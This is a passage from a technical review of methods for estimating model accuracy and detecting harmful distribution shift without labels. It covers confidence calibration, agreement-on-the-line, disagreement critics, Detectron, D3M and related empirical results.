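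The relative gains are substantial, but several of the estimates are still too inaccurate to act on. If a classifier's estimated sensitivity is 80% and the typical error is 16 points, the classifier may be missing 4% of positive cases or 36%. The errors for accuracy are much smaller because accuracy depends mostly on the common classes. Li and colleagues advise against relying on the precision estimates alone, especially when the positive class is very rare.

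They also chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, so the gains may be smaller on a new task. Averaging may not be necessary to estimate accuracy. On its own, ATC with temperature scaling had an average error of 2.9 points with separate parameters for each class and 4.5 points without them.

Calibrating by class only partly corrects accuracy estimates when label frequencies change. In one test, Li and colleagues applied a classifier to images from only the two classes that had been rarest in training. The class-specific methods reduced the average error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points. A network that has seen few examples of a class is likely to misclassify it as a common one, and the calibration for the common class then treats these mistakes as reliable predictions.

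Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes of scanner, protocol or site. They recommend that the patient population and the way experts assign labels stay the same, and preferably the prevalence of disease too. PAPE is designed for changes in the population. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of what has changed, which a two-sample test does not provide.

### Overconfident radar detectors and fixed label frequencies

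Teams can compare a model's predictions with the label frequencies they expect, instead of correcting its confidence scores. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to networks that decide whether a radar echo comes from a target or from clutter, such as reflections from the surroundings. Clutter changes over time, and verifying targets takes too long for continuous monitoring. They argue that average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy when clutter changes because it ignores the gap between predicted and true label frequencies.

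Their estimator uses *optimal transport*, which finds the way of turning one distribution into another that minimizes the average penalty. It matches the detector's outputs to a set of labels with the same frequencies as in the training data. The penalty for matching an output to a label can be one minus the probability that the detector gave that label, and the average penalty is the estimated error rate. Without the constraint on frequencies, each output would be matched to its most likely label, and the estimated accuracy would equal the average confidence. Adding the constraint can therefore raise the estimated error but not lower it.

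For example, suppose 20% of the training echoes were targets. In new clutter, the detector labels 40 of 100 echoes as targets, with 90% confidence, and the other 60 as clutter, with 95% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 93%. To keep the share of targets at 20%, the estimator has to match 20 of the 40 echoes labeled as targets to the clutter label, which raises the estimated error for each of those 20 from 0.1 to 0.9. The overall estimated error rises from 7% to 23%, and the estimated accuracy falls to 77%.

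If targets still make up 20% of echoes, at least 20 of the 40 detections are false, so an accuracy of 93% is impossible. If there are more targets than before, the detector may be working well and the estimate is far too low. The method thus treats the change in predictions as error, whereas a label shift method would treat it as a change in prevalence.

Zang and colleagues report that their estimator, and a version that limits the influence of anomalous echoes, consistently outperformed other label-free methods on measured radar data. But in census experiments by Białek and colleagues, a related method that also used the reference label frequencies estimated accuracy with an average error of 2.10 standard errors, compared with 1.62 for assuming that accuracy had not changed.

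## Estimating accuracy from disagreement between models

A model's confidence scores don't reveal errors it makes with high confidence, but comparing its predictions with a second model's might. If two models assign different labels to the same input, at least one is wrong, so a team can detect an error without knowing the correct label. The *disagreement rate* is the share of inputs to which the two models assign different labels.

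Suppose two models classify five skin lesions:

| Lesion | Model A | Model B | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mole | mole | mole |
| 2 | mole | melanoma | mole |
| 3 | mole | mole | melanoma |
| 4 | wart | mole | melanoma |
| 5 | melanoma | melanoma | melanoma |

The team sees only the two columns of predictions. The models disagree on lesions 2 and 4, so the disagreement rate is 40%. Each disagreement involves at least one error, so the models' average error rate is at least half of that, or 20%. The actual average is 50%, because both models are wrong about lesion 4 and both make the same mistake on lesion 3, which comparing their predictions can't detect. Disagreement sets no upper limit on the error rate, since two models that always agree could both be wrong every time. To estimate the error rate, a team has to assume something about how often the models make the same mistakes.

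### Copies of the same model

In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal reported that two networks of the same design, trained on separate datasets, disagree about as often as each is wrong. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that this nearly holds even if both networks train on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights or the order of the training examples. The table shows their averages for an 18-layer network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

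| What differs between the copies | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal, on average over pairs of copies, if the *ensemble* is calibrated. The ensemble is the collection of all copies that the training procedure could produce, and its probability for a label is the share of copies that predict it. If there are two labels, 0 and 1, and the ensemble is calibrated, then 0 is the correct label for a share q of the inputs on which a share q of copies predict 0.

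On those inputs, two randomly chosen copies disagree if one predicts 0 and the other 1, which has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). A share q of the inputs have the correct label 0, and a random copy gets these wrong with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q have the correct label 1, and a random copy gets these wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore also 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.8, both rates are 32%. The disagreement rate equals the error rate for every q, so the two are also equal over the data as a whole.

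In effect, the correct label behaves like the prediction of one more copy. The argument extends to more than two labels, and the gap between the two rates is at most the ensemble's calibration error, suitably averaged over the labels. The estimate applies to a typical single copy, not to a majority vote, which is wrong only 20% of the time at q = 0.8.

The theorem concerns an average over many copies, but in the experiments a single pair usually gave a close estimate. The theory does not explain this, because an ensemble of only two copies is poorly calibrated.

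### Calibration fails when it is needed

Checking the ensemble's calibration on the deployment data requires labels, and a team with labels could measure the error rate directly. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular for this reason, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their final version. Kirsch and Gal also give a shorter proof, which shows that the expected disagreement rate is the error rate implied by the ensemble's own probabilities. A single network's probabilities could replace the ensemble's. Estimating accuracy from disagreement between copies therefore requires the same kind of assumption as estimating it from average confidence, although ensembles tend to be better calibrated than single networks.

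Kirsch and Gal tested the assumption by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluating them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object. On both datasets, calibration got worse as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The assumption is therefore least reliable for inputs that cause disagreement or differ from the training data, which are the inputs a team most needs to check.

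Disagreement between copies can be much lower than their error rate. Suppose 95% of copies predict "benign" for each image in a group, but after a shift only 70% of the images are benign. Two copies disagree on 9.5% of the images, while a typical copy is wrong on 32%.

The experiments were less discouraging than the theory. In Kirsch and Gal's experiments, the error rate still rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate. Jiang and colleagues trained each network on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested it on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error in nine of the twelve combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. A team with only the unlabelled pictures could not have known which combinations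 would fail.

### Agreement-on-the-line

A later method doesn't need disagreement to equal error. Miller and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for many shifts, models' accuracies on reference data and on shifted data lie close to a straight line. A team could use that line to estimate any model's accuracy in deployment, but fitting the line requires labels from the shifted data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree lie on nearly the same line, so a team can estimate the line from agreement, which requires no labels.

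The line is straight on a probit scale, which replaces each percentage p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p below it. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so differences near 100% count for more. The method has five steps:

1. Collect several networks trained for the same task and measure each one's accuracy on the reference data.
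2. For every pair, measure how often the two networks agree on the reference inputs and how often they agree on the deployment inputs.
3. Convert these agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
4. Check that the points lie close to the line.
5. Convert each network's reference accuracy to the probit scale, multiply by a, add b, and convert the result back to a percentage.

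For CIFAR-10.1, the newly collected test set, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on the reference data has a probit value of 1.645. The line maps this to 1.205, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 88.6%. The true accuracy line gives 87.9%.

This simple version uses a network's agreement with the others only to fit the line. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each pair's own agreement in deployment. If both lines have the same slope and intercept, then for any pair

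mean deployment accuracy = deployment agreement + a × (mean reference accuracy − reference agreement),

with every quantity on the probit scale. Each pair provides one such equation, and least squares finds the accuracies that fit all the equations best. This requires at least three networks.

Baek and colleagues compared the method with several others, including average thresholded confidence (ATC) and the plain agreement rate. The table shows the average absolute error in percentage points.

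| Shift | ALine-D | ATC | Plain agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another new test set | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images, new years and regions | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Cell images from new experiments | 0.3 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
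| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

ALine-D was usually the best method on the first six shifts, where the points lay close to a line, though often by a small margin. Baek and colleagues report an error of 2 percentage points or less on such shifts, but their table has two exceptions.

In the last two rows, the accuracies did not lie on a line. This was detectable without labels, because a line explained only 23% of the variance in agreement rates for the tissue images and 42% for the wildlife photographs, compared with at least 97% for the shifts where the accuracies did follow a line. Confidence methods offer no comparable warning. But a good fit does not guarantee a good estimate. For CIFAR-10.2, the line explained 99.6% of the variance in agreement, yet its slope was too steep. For a network with 95% reference accuracy, it gives an accuracy of 87.6% on CIFAR-10.2,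 while the line fitted to the accuracies gives 83.6%.

Snapshots of a single network at different stages of training can replace the hundreds of separate networks. When Baek and colleagues used such snapshots, their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. The models do have to be neural networks, because for random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods, the agreement line had a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line.

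### Foundation models

Developers now usually start from a pretrained foundation model and fine-tune it lightly, so the copies may be too similar for their disagreement to indicate accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making copies differ: random starting weights in the final layer, a different order of training examples, and different subsets of the data. Only random starting weights reliably made the line for agreement match the line for accuracy. Copies made in the other two ways kept agreeing on shifted data even as their accuracy fell, so the accuracy estimates were too high.

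On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the average error was 15% of the true accuracy when the models started from different random final layers, 37% when they saw the training data in different orders, and 36% when they were trained on different subsets. Fine-tuned language models from different families, such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama, also followed a common line. On questions about Amazon reviews, ALine-D had an average error of 3.6%, compared with 24% for ATC. On ImageNetV2, ATC had the lower error, at 3.0% compared with 8.4% for ALine-D. These comparisons leave out shifts where the agreement rates fitted a line poorly.

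The method did not work reliably for pretrained models used without fine-tuning. This is a serious restriction, since many people now use language models that way.

### When the accuracy line slopes the wrong way

The line can also slope downwards, so that the models with the best reference accuracy do worst after the shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this effect by combining wrong training labels with a misleading cue. In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit usually indicated its label during training, but did so less reliably after the shift. Models with higher accuracy before the shift also had higher accuracy after it when few training labels were wrong, but lower accuracy when many were.

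The same reversal appeared in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, where the region was the misleading cue. It occurred only when the networks had memorized the wrong labels. To fit a mislabelled image, a network has to use irrelevant details, and a shift in those details then changes its predictions. Stopping training earlier restored a positive relation between reference accuracy and accuracy after the shift. In simulations with wrong labels, more data made accuracy after the shift worse. When the relation is reversed, a team that picks its model by reference accuracy would choose badly. There is no general proof that the agreement line must also slope downwards.

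Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, later tested ten estimators, including agreement-on-the-line and ATC, on a wider range of shifts, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. Most estimators did well on artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, which earlier studies had used most often, but they generally did poorly on natural shifts. Good results on corrupted photographs are therefore weak evidence that an estimator will work on data from a new hospital.

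### A critic trained to disagree

An estimate that is right on average can still be much too optimistic for a particular shift. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead look for an upper limit on the error rate. Their method trains a second model, the *critic*, to agree with the deployed model on reference data and disagree with it on deployment data.

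The *disagreement discrepancy* between two models is their disagreement rate in deployment minus their disagreement rate on the reference data. If the second model always predicted the correct label, the discrepancy would equal the rise in the first model's error rate. The correct labels in deployment are unknown, but they were not chosen to maximize the discrepancy, so a critic model trained to maximize it should find a discrepancy at least as large as the rise in error rate.

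The critic must be simple. Without restrictions, it could learn to recognize deployment inputs and contradict the model on every one of them, which would give a useless limit of about 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg use a linear classifier that takes either the deployed network's internal features or its raw outputs. After training, the team measures both disagreement rates on cases it had set aside. With n reference cases and m deployment cases, the limit is

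reference error + disagreement discrepancy + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)),

where the last term allows for sampling error and δ is the accepted probability that sampling error breaks the limit.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 8% on the reference data, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of reference cases and 20% of deployment cases. Disagreement is 17 points higher in deployment, so the upper limit on the model's deployment error rate is 25% before allowing for sampling error. With 5,000 cases in each set and δ = 1%, sampling error adds 4.8 points, so the model should be wrong on at most 30% of deployment cases. With 1,000 cases in each set, sampling error would add 10.7 points.

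The guarantee depends on the assumption that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labels. Apart from sampling error, this assumption is true exactly when the limit holds, so a team cannot verify it without labels. The argument for it is that a simple rule can usually approximate the correct labels using the network's features. If every simple rule that fits the reference labels implies a low error rate, the true error rate is unlikely to be high.

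Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets. The table covers networks trained by standard methods, and its last column gives the share of cases where the true error rate was at or below the predicted rate.

| Method | Average absolute error | True error within prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 17% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% |
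| Critic using internal features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic using raw outputs | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| Critic using raw outputs, no sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% |

An estimator that erred equally often in both directions would score about 50% in the last column, so the confidence methods were usually too optimistic. The critic was almost never too optimistic, but its limits were loose. A limit that is 15 points too high may be enough to approve a model for a low-risk task, but is often too vague for a hospital to act on.

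The limit held in only 75% of cases for networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, which deliberately make reference and deployment inputs look alike inside the network. A critic that uses the network's outputs then has little basis for distinguishing the two sets of inputs, so the measured discrepancy is small whether or not the predictions are right. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this failure. The limit still held in every case when the critic used internal features.

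Training can also fail to find the critic with the largest discrepancy. A disagreement rate counts cases, and standard training cannot maximize a count directly, so it optimizes a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that even a critic that optimizes the earlier substitutes perfectly can miss the largest discrepancy, which makes the limit on the error rate too low. Their replacement does not have this flaw, and it found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of their test scenarios. Detectron and D3M also use models trained to disagree, but to raise an alarm about harmful shift rather than to set an upper limit on the error rate.

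### Errors that models share

Comparing models with each other cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. With two possible labels, the disagreement rate is

d = e_A + e_B − 2s,

where e_A and e_B are the two error rates and s is the share of inputs that both models get wrong. Suppose each model is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, s is 4% and they disagree on 32% of inputs. If they share half their errors, they disagree on 20%, which is the case where disagreement equals error. If they share nine tenths, they disagree on only 4%, and a team that read this as the error rate would be off by 16 points.

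Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

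Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to share errors. Neither explains why models from the same company shared more errors than other pairs. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where they knew it, for size and architecture. Picking models from different companies therefore reduces shared errors less than one might hope, particularly if the models are all accurate.

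Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers in place of the correct ones to grade the others. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because mistakes they shared with the grader counted as correct. The overstatement was largest for models from the same company as the grader. The method understated the accuracy of models better than the grader, because their correct answers were marked wrong whenever the grader was wrong.

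Newer models also seem to be more alike. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that people and language models picked out of documents. They measured how much two selections overlapped beyond what sentence position and length would explain. Two models from 2024 scored 0.056, 1.4 times the score for two human readers. Two models from 2026 scored 0.178, 4.4 times the human score. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but it levelled off at about the same point as agreement between readers. Because this task has no correct answers, the extra agreement between models is not necessarily error, but it is not evidence of accuracy either.

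### Estimating accuracy from agreement among language models

With three or more models, a team can estimate each one's accuracy separately if it assumes that their errors are independent. Let a₁₂ be the rate at which models 1 and 2 agree on questions with two possible answers, and let p₁ and p₂ be their accuracies, which are the same for both answers. Independence implies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

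Three models give three such equations with three unknowns. For example, if the three pairs of models agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, and every model does better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%.

Shared errors raise all three estimates. Suppose all three models give the same wrong answer to every tenth question and behave as before on the rest. Their true accuracies drop to 81%, 72% and 63%. But the models agree on the questions they all get wrong, so the same calculation gives 90%, 83% and 74%. The estimates still rank the models correctly, but each is 9 to 11 points too high.

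*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) also assumes independent errors, but uses agreement to decide how much weight each language model's answer should get. The method starts with a guess at each model's reliability and calculates how likely each proposed answer is to be correct. It then uses those probabilities to update the reliabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

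They tried this with nine small models on 1,560 questions. The weighted answers were right 76.9% of the time, about two percentage points more than the best single model and about the same as with weights learned from labels. Agreement was therefore good enough to decide which models to trust more, but Rozza and colleagues warn that the fitted reliabilities may not equal the models' true accuracies.

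Recent work also finds that agreement is a good guide to relative accuracy. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used three models to infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The models were almost always more accurate in the settings where they agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between agreement and accuracy. The study recommends measuring agreement as an early test of whether a task is feasible, which is a more modest use than estimating an error rate.

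*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models, each in two modes, on reading the direction of symbols on eye charts. Agreement with the most common answer was close to accuracy, at 97.2% against 97.0% for one of the best and 44.2% against 43.0% for one of the worst, because the most common answer was usually correct. On one chart, every symbol pointed right and the models tended to answer "right" regardless of the symbol, so agreement there was weak evidence of whether they could read the symbols.

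*NepPlural* (2026) describes a case where agreement between models was misleading because they made the same error. Three language models labelled Nepali comments about migration by persona, meaning the point of view each comment expressed. When they had to choose a persona for every comment, the models agreed with each other but assigned personas to comments in which human annotators saw none. A check based on agreement would have accepted all the labels. On comments where both annotators had chosen a persona, the labels scored 0.83 to 0.88, so the models could distinguish the personas. Letting the models answer "no persona" fixed most of the problem, but all three still labelled a question about savings abroad as support for migration.

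## Telling harmful changes from harmless ones without labels

COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects, taken from all sides. Rabanser and colleagues used the photographs taken at 0° to 175° as reference images and those taken at 180° to 355° as deployment images. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The detection was correct, because the tests found no shift when the researchers shuffled the angles before splitting the images. They also found a real but harmless difference between MNIST's own training and test sets.

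*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports similar cases for tabular foundation models. On four datasets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, accuracy fell by less than 4.84 percentage points. The paper counts these drops as harmless because sampling error could explain them, though drops of that size might still matter to a bank. Five standard detectors still separated the old data from the new almost perfectly. The paper's own test, CALD, is meant to respond to harm, but it also raised alarms on all four datasets for at least one of the two models it monitored.

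A large shift can be harmless because the effect on accuracy depends on where the shift occurs. Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on input x. If e(x) stays the same, the error rate changes by

∫ e(x) [Q(x) − P(x)] dx.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of images from scanners A and B and on 20% of those from scanner C. Moving 40% of all images from A to B leaves the error rate unchanged, while moving only 10% from A to C raises it by 1.5 percentage points. A two-sample test detects the first shift much more easily, because it measures the change in the input distribution, Q(x) − P(x), and does not take into account the error rate at each input, e(x).

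### The cost of acting on every alarm

Suppose a service tests one batch a week, and over a year 30 batches are unchanged, 20 have a harmless shift and 2 have a harmful one. A test that detects 90% of shifts and has a 5% false alarm rate raises about 21 alarms, only two of them for harmful shifts. A stricter significance level would remove the one or two alarms on unchanged batches but leave most of the 18 on harmless shifts.

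If the service retrains the model after every alarm, it has to validate the model again each time. If it withdraws the model, patients lose whatever benefit the model provided. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) warn that a hospital whose patients trigger the alarm may end up with worse care than hospitals where the monitor raises no alarm. Their monitor quickly raised an alarm when a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities received photographs of other people.

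### Detectron

That monitor, Detectron, is designed to ignore shifts that the model can handle. For example, Ginsberg and colleagues trained a network on digits rotated by 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, and it was about equally accurate at every angle they tried between −5° and 85°. A shift to digits rotated by 30° would be easy to detect but harmless.

The idea behind Detectron is that many different models can fit the same training data. If they all give the same answer for a new input, the training data probably determine that answer. If they give different answers, the deployed model's prediction is partly arbitrary. The test has five steps:

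1. Collect a batch of N deployment inputs and the deployed model's predictions for them.
2. Train a second model of the same type to predict the correct labels on the original training data but to disagree with the deployed model on the batch.
3. Set aside the inputs on which the two disagree and train another model to disagree on the rest, up to a total of five models. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch on which at least one of them differs from the deployed model.
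4. Do the same for 100 random batches of N reference cases, to find out how much disagreement to expect without a shift.
5. Raise an alarm if the rate for the deployment batch is above the 95th percentile of the reference rates.

For example, the new models might disagree with the deployed model on 6 of 20 inputs in the first round, 3 more in the second, 1 more in the third and none after that, so the disagreement rate is 50%. If 95 of the 100 reference batches had a rate of 35% or less, Detectron raises an alarm.

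Fitting the training data takes priority in the second step. Each deployment input has a weight of 1/(N + 1), so disagreeing on the entire batch counts for less than getting one more training case right. But a large network can eventually learn to disagree on any batch. The disagreement rates for shifted and unshifted batches then both reach 100%, and the test can't tell them apart. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore stop training early and suggest aiming for a rate of about 50% on unshifted data. The flaw that Marchant and colleagues found in earlier methods of training for disagreement affects Detectron only when there are more than two labels.

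Detectron infers harm from disagreement between models, which assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same and that this type of model can learn it. If the true boundary between two classes is curved but the models can only learn straight ones, they may all extend the boundary in the same wrong direction. They then agree, and Detectron misses the shift. Very flexible models can cause false alarms instead, because they disagree even on inputs just outside the training data, where the deployed model may still be accurate.

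### D3M

Detectron has to train new models for every batch, which takes a lot of compute and requires permanent access to the training data. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring), a three-stage method that avoids both problems.

In the first stage, the team trains a network with a Bayesian last layer, which gives each input a probability distribution over label scores instead of a single set of scores. Averaging over this distribution gives the model's prediction.

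The second stage is calibration. The team draws a batch of m reference inputs and uses the network's distributions to draw 5,000 alternative sets of labels for it. The *maximum disagreement rate* is the largest share of the batch on which any of these sets differs from the model's predictions:

φ = max_k (1/m) Σ_i I[ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i],

where ȳ_i is the prediction for input i and ŷ_i^(k) is its label in set k. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how φ varies without a shift.

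In the third stage, deployment, the team calculates φ for a batch of m inputs and raises an alarm if φ is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the 1,000 reference values, where α is the significance level.

D3M is closer to a confidence test than its description suggests. It draws each input's label separately. With the settings that Nguyen and colleagues used on all but one dataset, a drawn label differs from the model's prediction with probability one minus the model's confidence. The maximum disagreement rate therefore depends only on the confidences and tends to rise as they fall. For 20 inputs with 90% confidence each, the largest disagreement among 5,000 sets of drawn labels is usually 8 inputs. With 80% confidence, it is usually 11 or 12. D3M is therefore unlikely to raise an alarm if the model is wrong but highly confident on the new inputs.

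### Detection with 10, 20 and 50 cases

Both groups tested their monitors on three shifts that lower performance. In Ginsberg and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 93% to 81% on tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) and from 87% to 77% on CIFAR-10.1. For heart disease records from different countries, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.70. The table gives the percentage of batches of 10, 20 and 50 cases that raised an alarm.

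| Method | Camelyon17 | CIFAR-10.1 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 16, 38, 87 | 7, 5, 12 | 13, 22, 46 |
| Domain classifier | 11, 59, 59 | 3, 4, 4 | 15, 51, 98 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 97, 100, 96 | 37, 54, 83 | 24, 57, 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 97, 100, 100 | 35, 56, 92 | 45, 88, 100 |
| D3M | 89, 93, 99 | 40, 45, 74 | 38, 25, 69 |

The entropy version of Detectron tests how uncertain all the models' combined predictions are, instead of counting disagreements. It was the best method overall, but Nguyen and colleagues left it out of their comparison. Their comparison also favours D3M, which they ran at a 10% significance level, while their figures for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%.

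D3M's results also varied widely between training runs. On the heart disease data, the standard deviation across ten runs was 19 percentage points with 10 cases, 28 with 20 and 33 with 50. These figures leave out runs in which D3M raised alarms on 10% or more of unshifted batches. A team that trains the monitor once could get a much better or worse detector than the averages suggest. With 200 cases, D3M detected at least 99% of the shifted batches on all three datasets.

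All three shifts were harmful, so the table does not show whether the monitors ignore harmless ones.

### Hospital records with a harmless and a harmful shift

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a harmless shift, using the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. They trained a model on patients admitted up to 2017 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms. Several methods that measure the distance between distributions "heavily flag these changes", so the data had shifted.

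They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches of 200 patients with a growing share over 85. Within 14 days, 0.8% of the younger group and 7.8% of the older group died. As the share of older patients grew, the model's performance fell and D3M raised more alarms. The other methods also detected this shift, so D3M's advantage was that it ignored the harmless change over time. This is the most relevant evidence for D3M, but it comes from one harmless shift in one dataset.

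### Disagreement without harm, and harm without disagreement

As with Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, harmful changes should cause disagreement because the correct labelling rule is one of the models that could disagree. This assumes that the rule has not changed and that the monitor's type of model can represent it.

A monitor that searches for disagreement between classifiers can raise a false alarm when a shift is harmless. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a perfect classifier whose inputs move into a region with no training data. The classifier still gets every case right, but another boundary can fit the training data equally well and differ in the new region, so the monitor finds disagreement and raises an alarm.

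Nguyen and colleagues try to rule out such cases by proving that a rise in disagreement implies harm if it is more than twice the *total variation distance* between P and Q. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of inputs. But no shift can meet the condition, because the inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement can rise by at most the distance itself. Their guarantee against false alarms therefore applies to shifts that do not increase disagreement, which leaves out some shifts that do not reduce accuracy.

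A harmful shift can also leave the maximum disagreement rate unchanged if some model that fits the training data already disagrees with the deployed model on many reference cases. Nguyen and colleagues show that more deployment data does not help in this situation, which is less likely when the deployed model is accurate.

### Predicting the model's errors

Amoukou and colleagues use a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. This can be easier than predicting the correct label. For example, if a lending model does badly on self-employed applicants, the second model only has to recognize those applicants.

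The team trains the predictor on one part of the labelled data and uses another part to choose two thresholds. One defines a large error, and the other is the predicted error above which the monitor flags a case. Amoukou and colleagues choose the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping wrong flags below 20% of all flags. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of flagged cases and calculates

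minimum share of large errors = share flagged in deployment − share wrongly flagged in the reference data.

Suppose 10% of reference cases have a large error, and the predictor flags 8% of cases, 6.4% correctly and 1.6% wrongly. If it flags 15% of deployment cases, at least 13.4% (15% minus 1.6%) should have a large error. The monitor raises an alarm if this figure exceeds 10% by more than the tolerance plus an allowance for sampling error. A more sensitive version compares the 13.4% with the 6.4% of reference cases that the predictor flagged correctly. Like a test martingale, the monitor limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

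The method assumes that wrong flags do not become more common in deployment. A harmless shift can break this assumption if it brings in cases that look difficult but the model gets right. If wrong flags rose from 1.6% to 8.6% and correct flags stayed at 6.4%, the monitor would again flag 15% of cases and could raise an alarm although nothing had got worse. In the experiments, the assumption held for about half of the shifts, and in the other half wrong flags often rose by less than one percentage point.

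On simulated shifts in four tabular datasets, the sensitive version detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. It did this with poor predictors, which explained at most 26% of the variation in errors. A monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. To create the shifts, Amoukou and colleagues removed most members of some group from the main model's training data and brought them back in deployment. They kept the group in the predictor's training data, so the predictor could learn that the main model did badly on it. The predictor would have no such information about a group that first appears in deployment.

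On US census data, with models trained in one state and applied to others, the monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, but only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The detection rate is low partly because Amoukou and colleagues counted any increase in error, however small, as harmful.

They also compared the monitor with Detectron on health survey data. With the largest batches, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The error predictor detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false. However, Detectron raised alarms on 1,126 of 1,700 batches of 100 cases that contained no shift, when its default 5% level should have produced about 85. Its calibration had probably failed in this experiment, so the comparison is weak evidence about how Detectron treats harmless shifts.

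### Monitoring feature attributions

Another approach monitors how the model uses its inputs. *Shapley values* split the difference between a prediction and the average prediction into contributions from each feature. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares the distributions of these contributions on reference data and new data, and calls a difference between them *explanation shift*.

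If the model ignores a feature, that feature's contribution is always zero, so a change in that feature alone raises no alarm. The contributions can also reveal changes that tests on single features miss. In an experiment in *Explanation Shift* (2023), an earlier paper on the same method, the label depended on the product of two features. The relation between the features changed, but each feature's distribution stayed the same. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the features did not detect the change, but the same tests on the Shapley values did.

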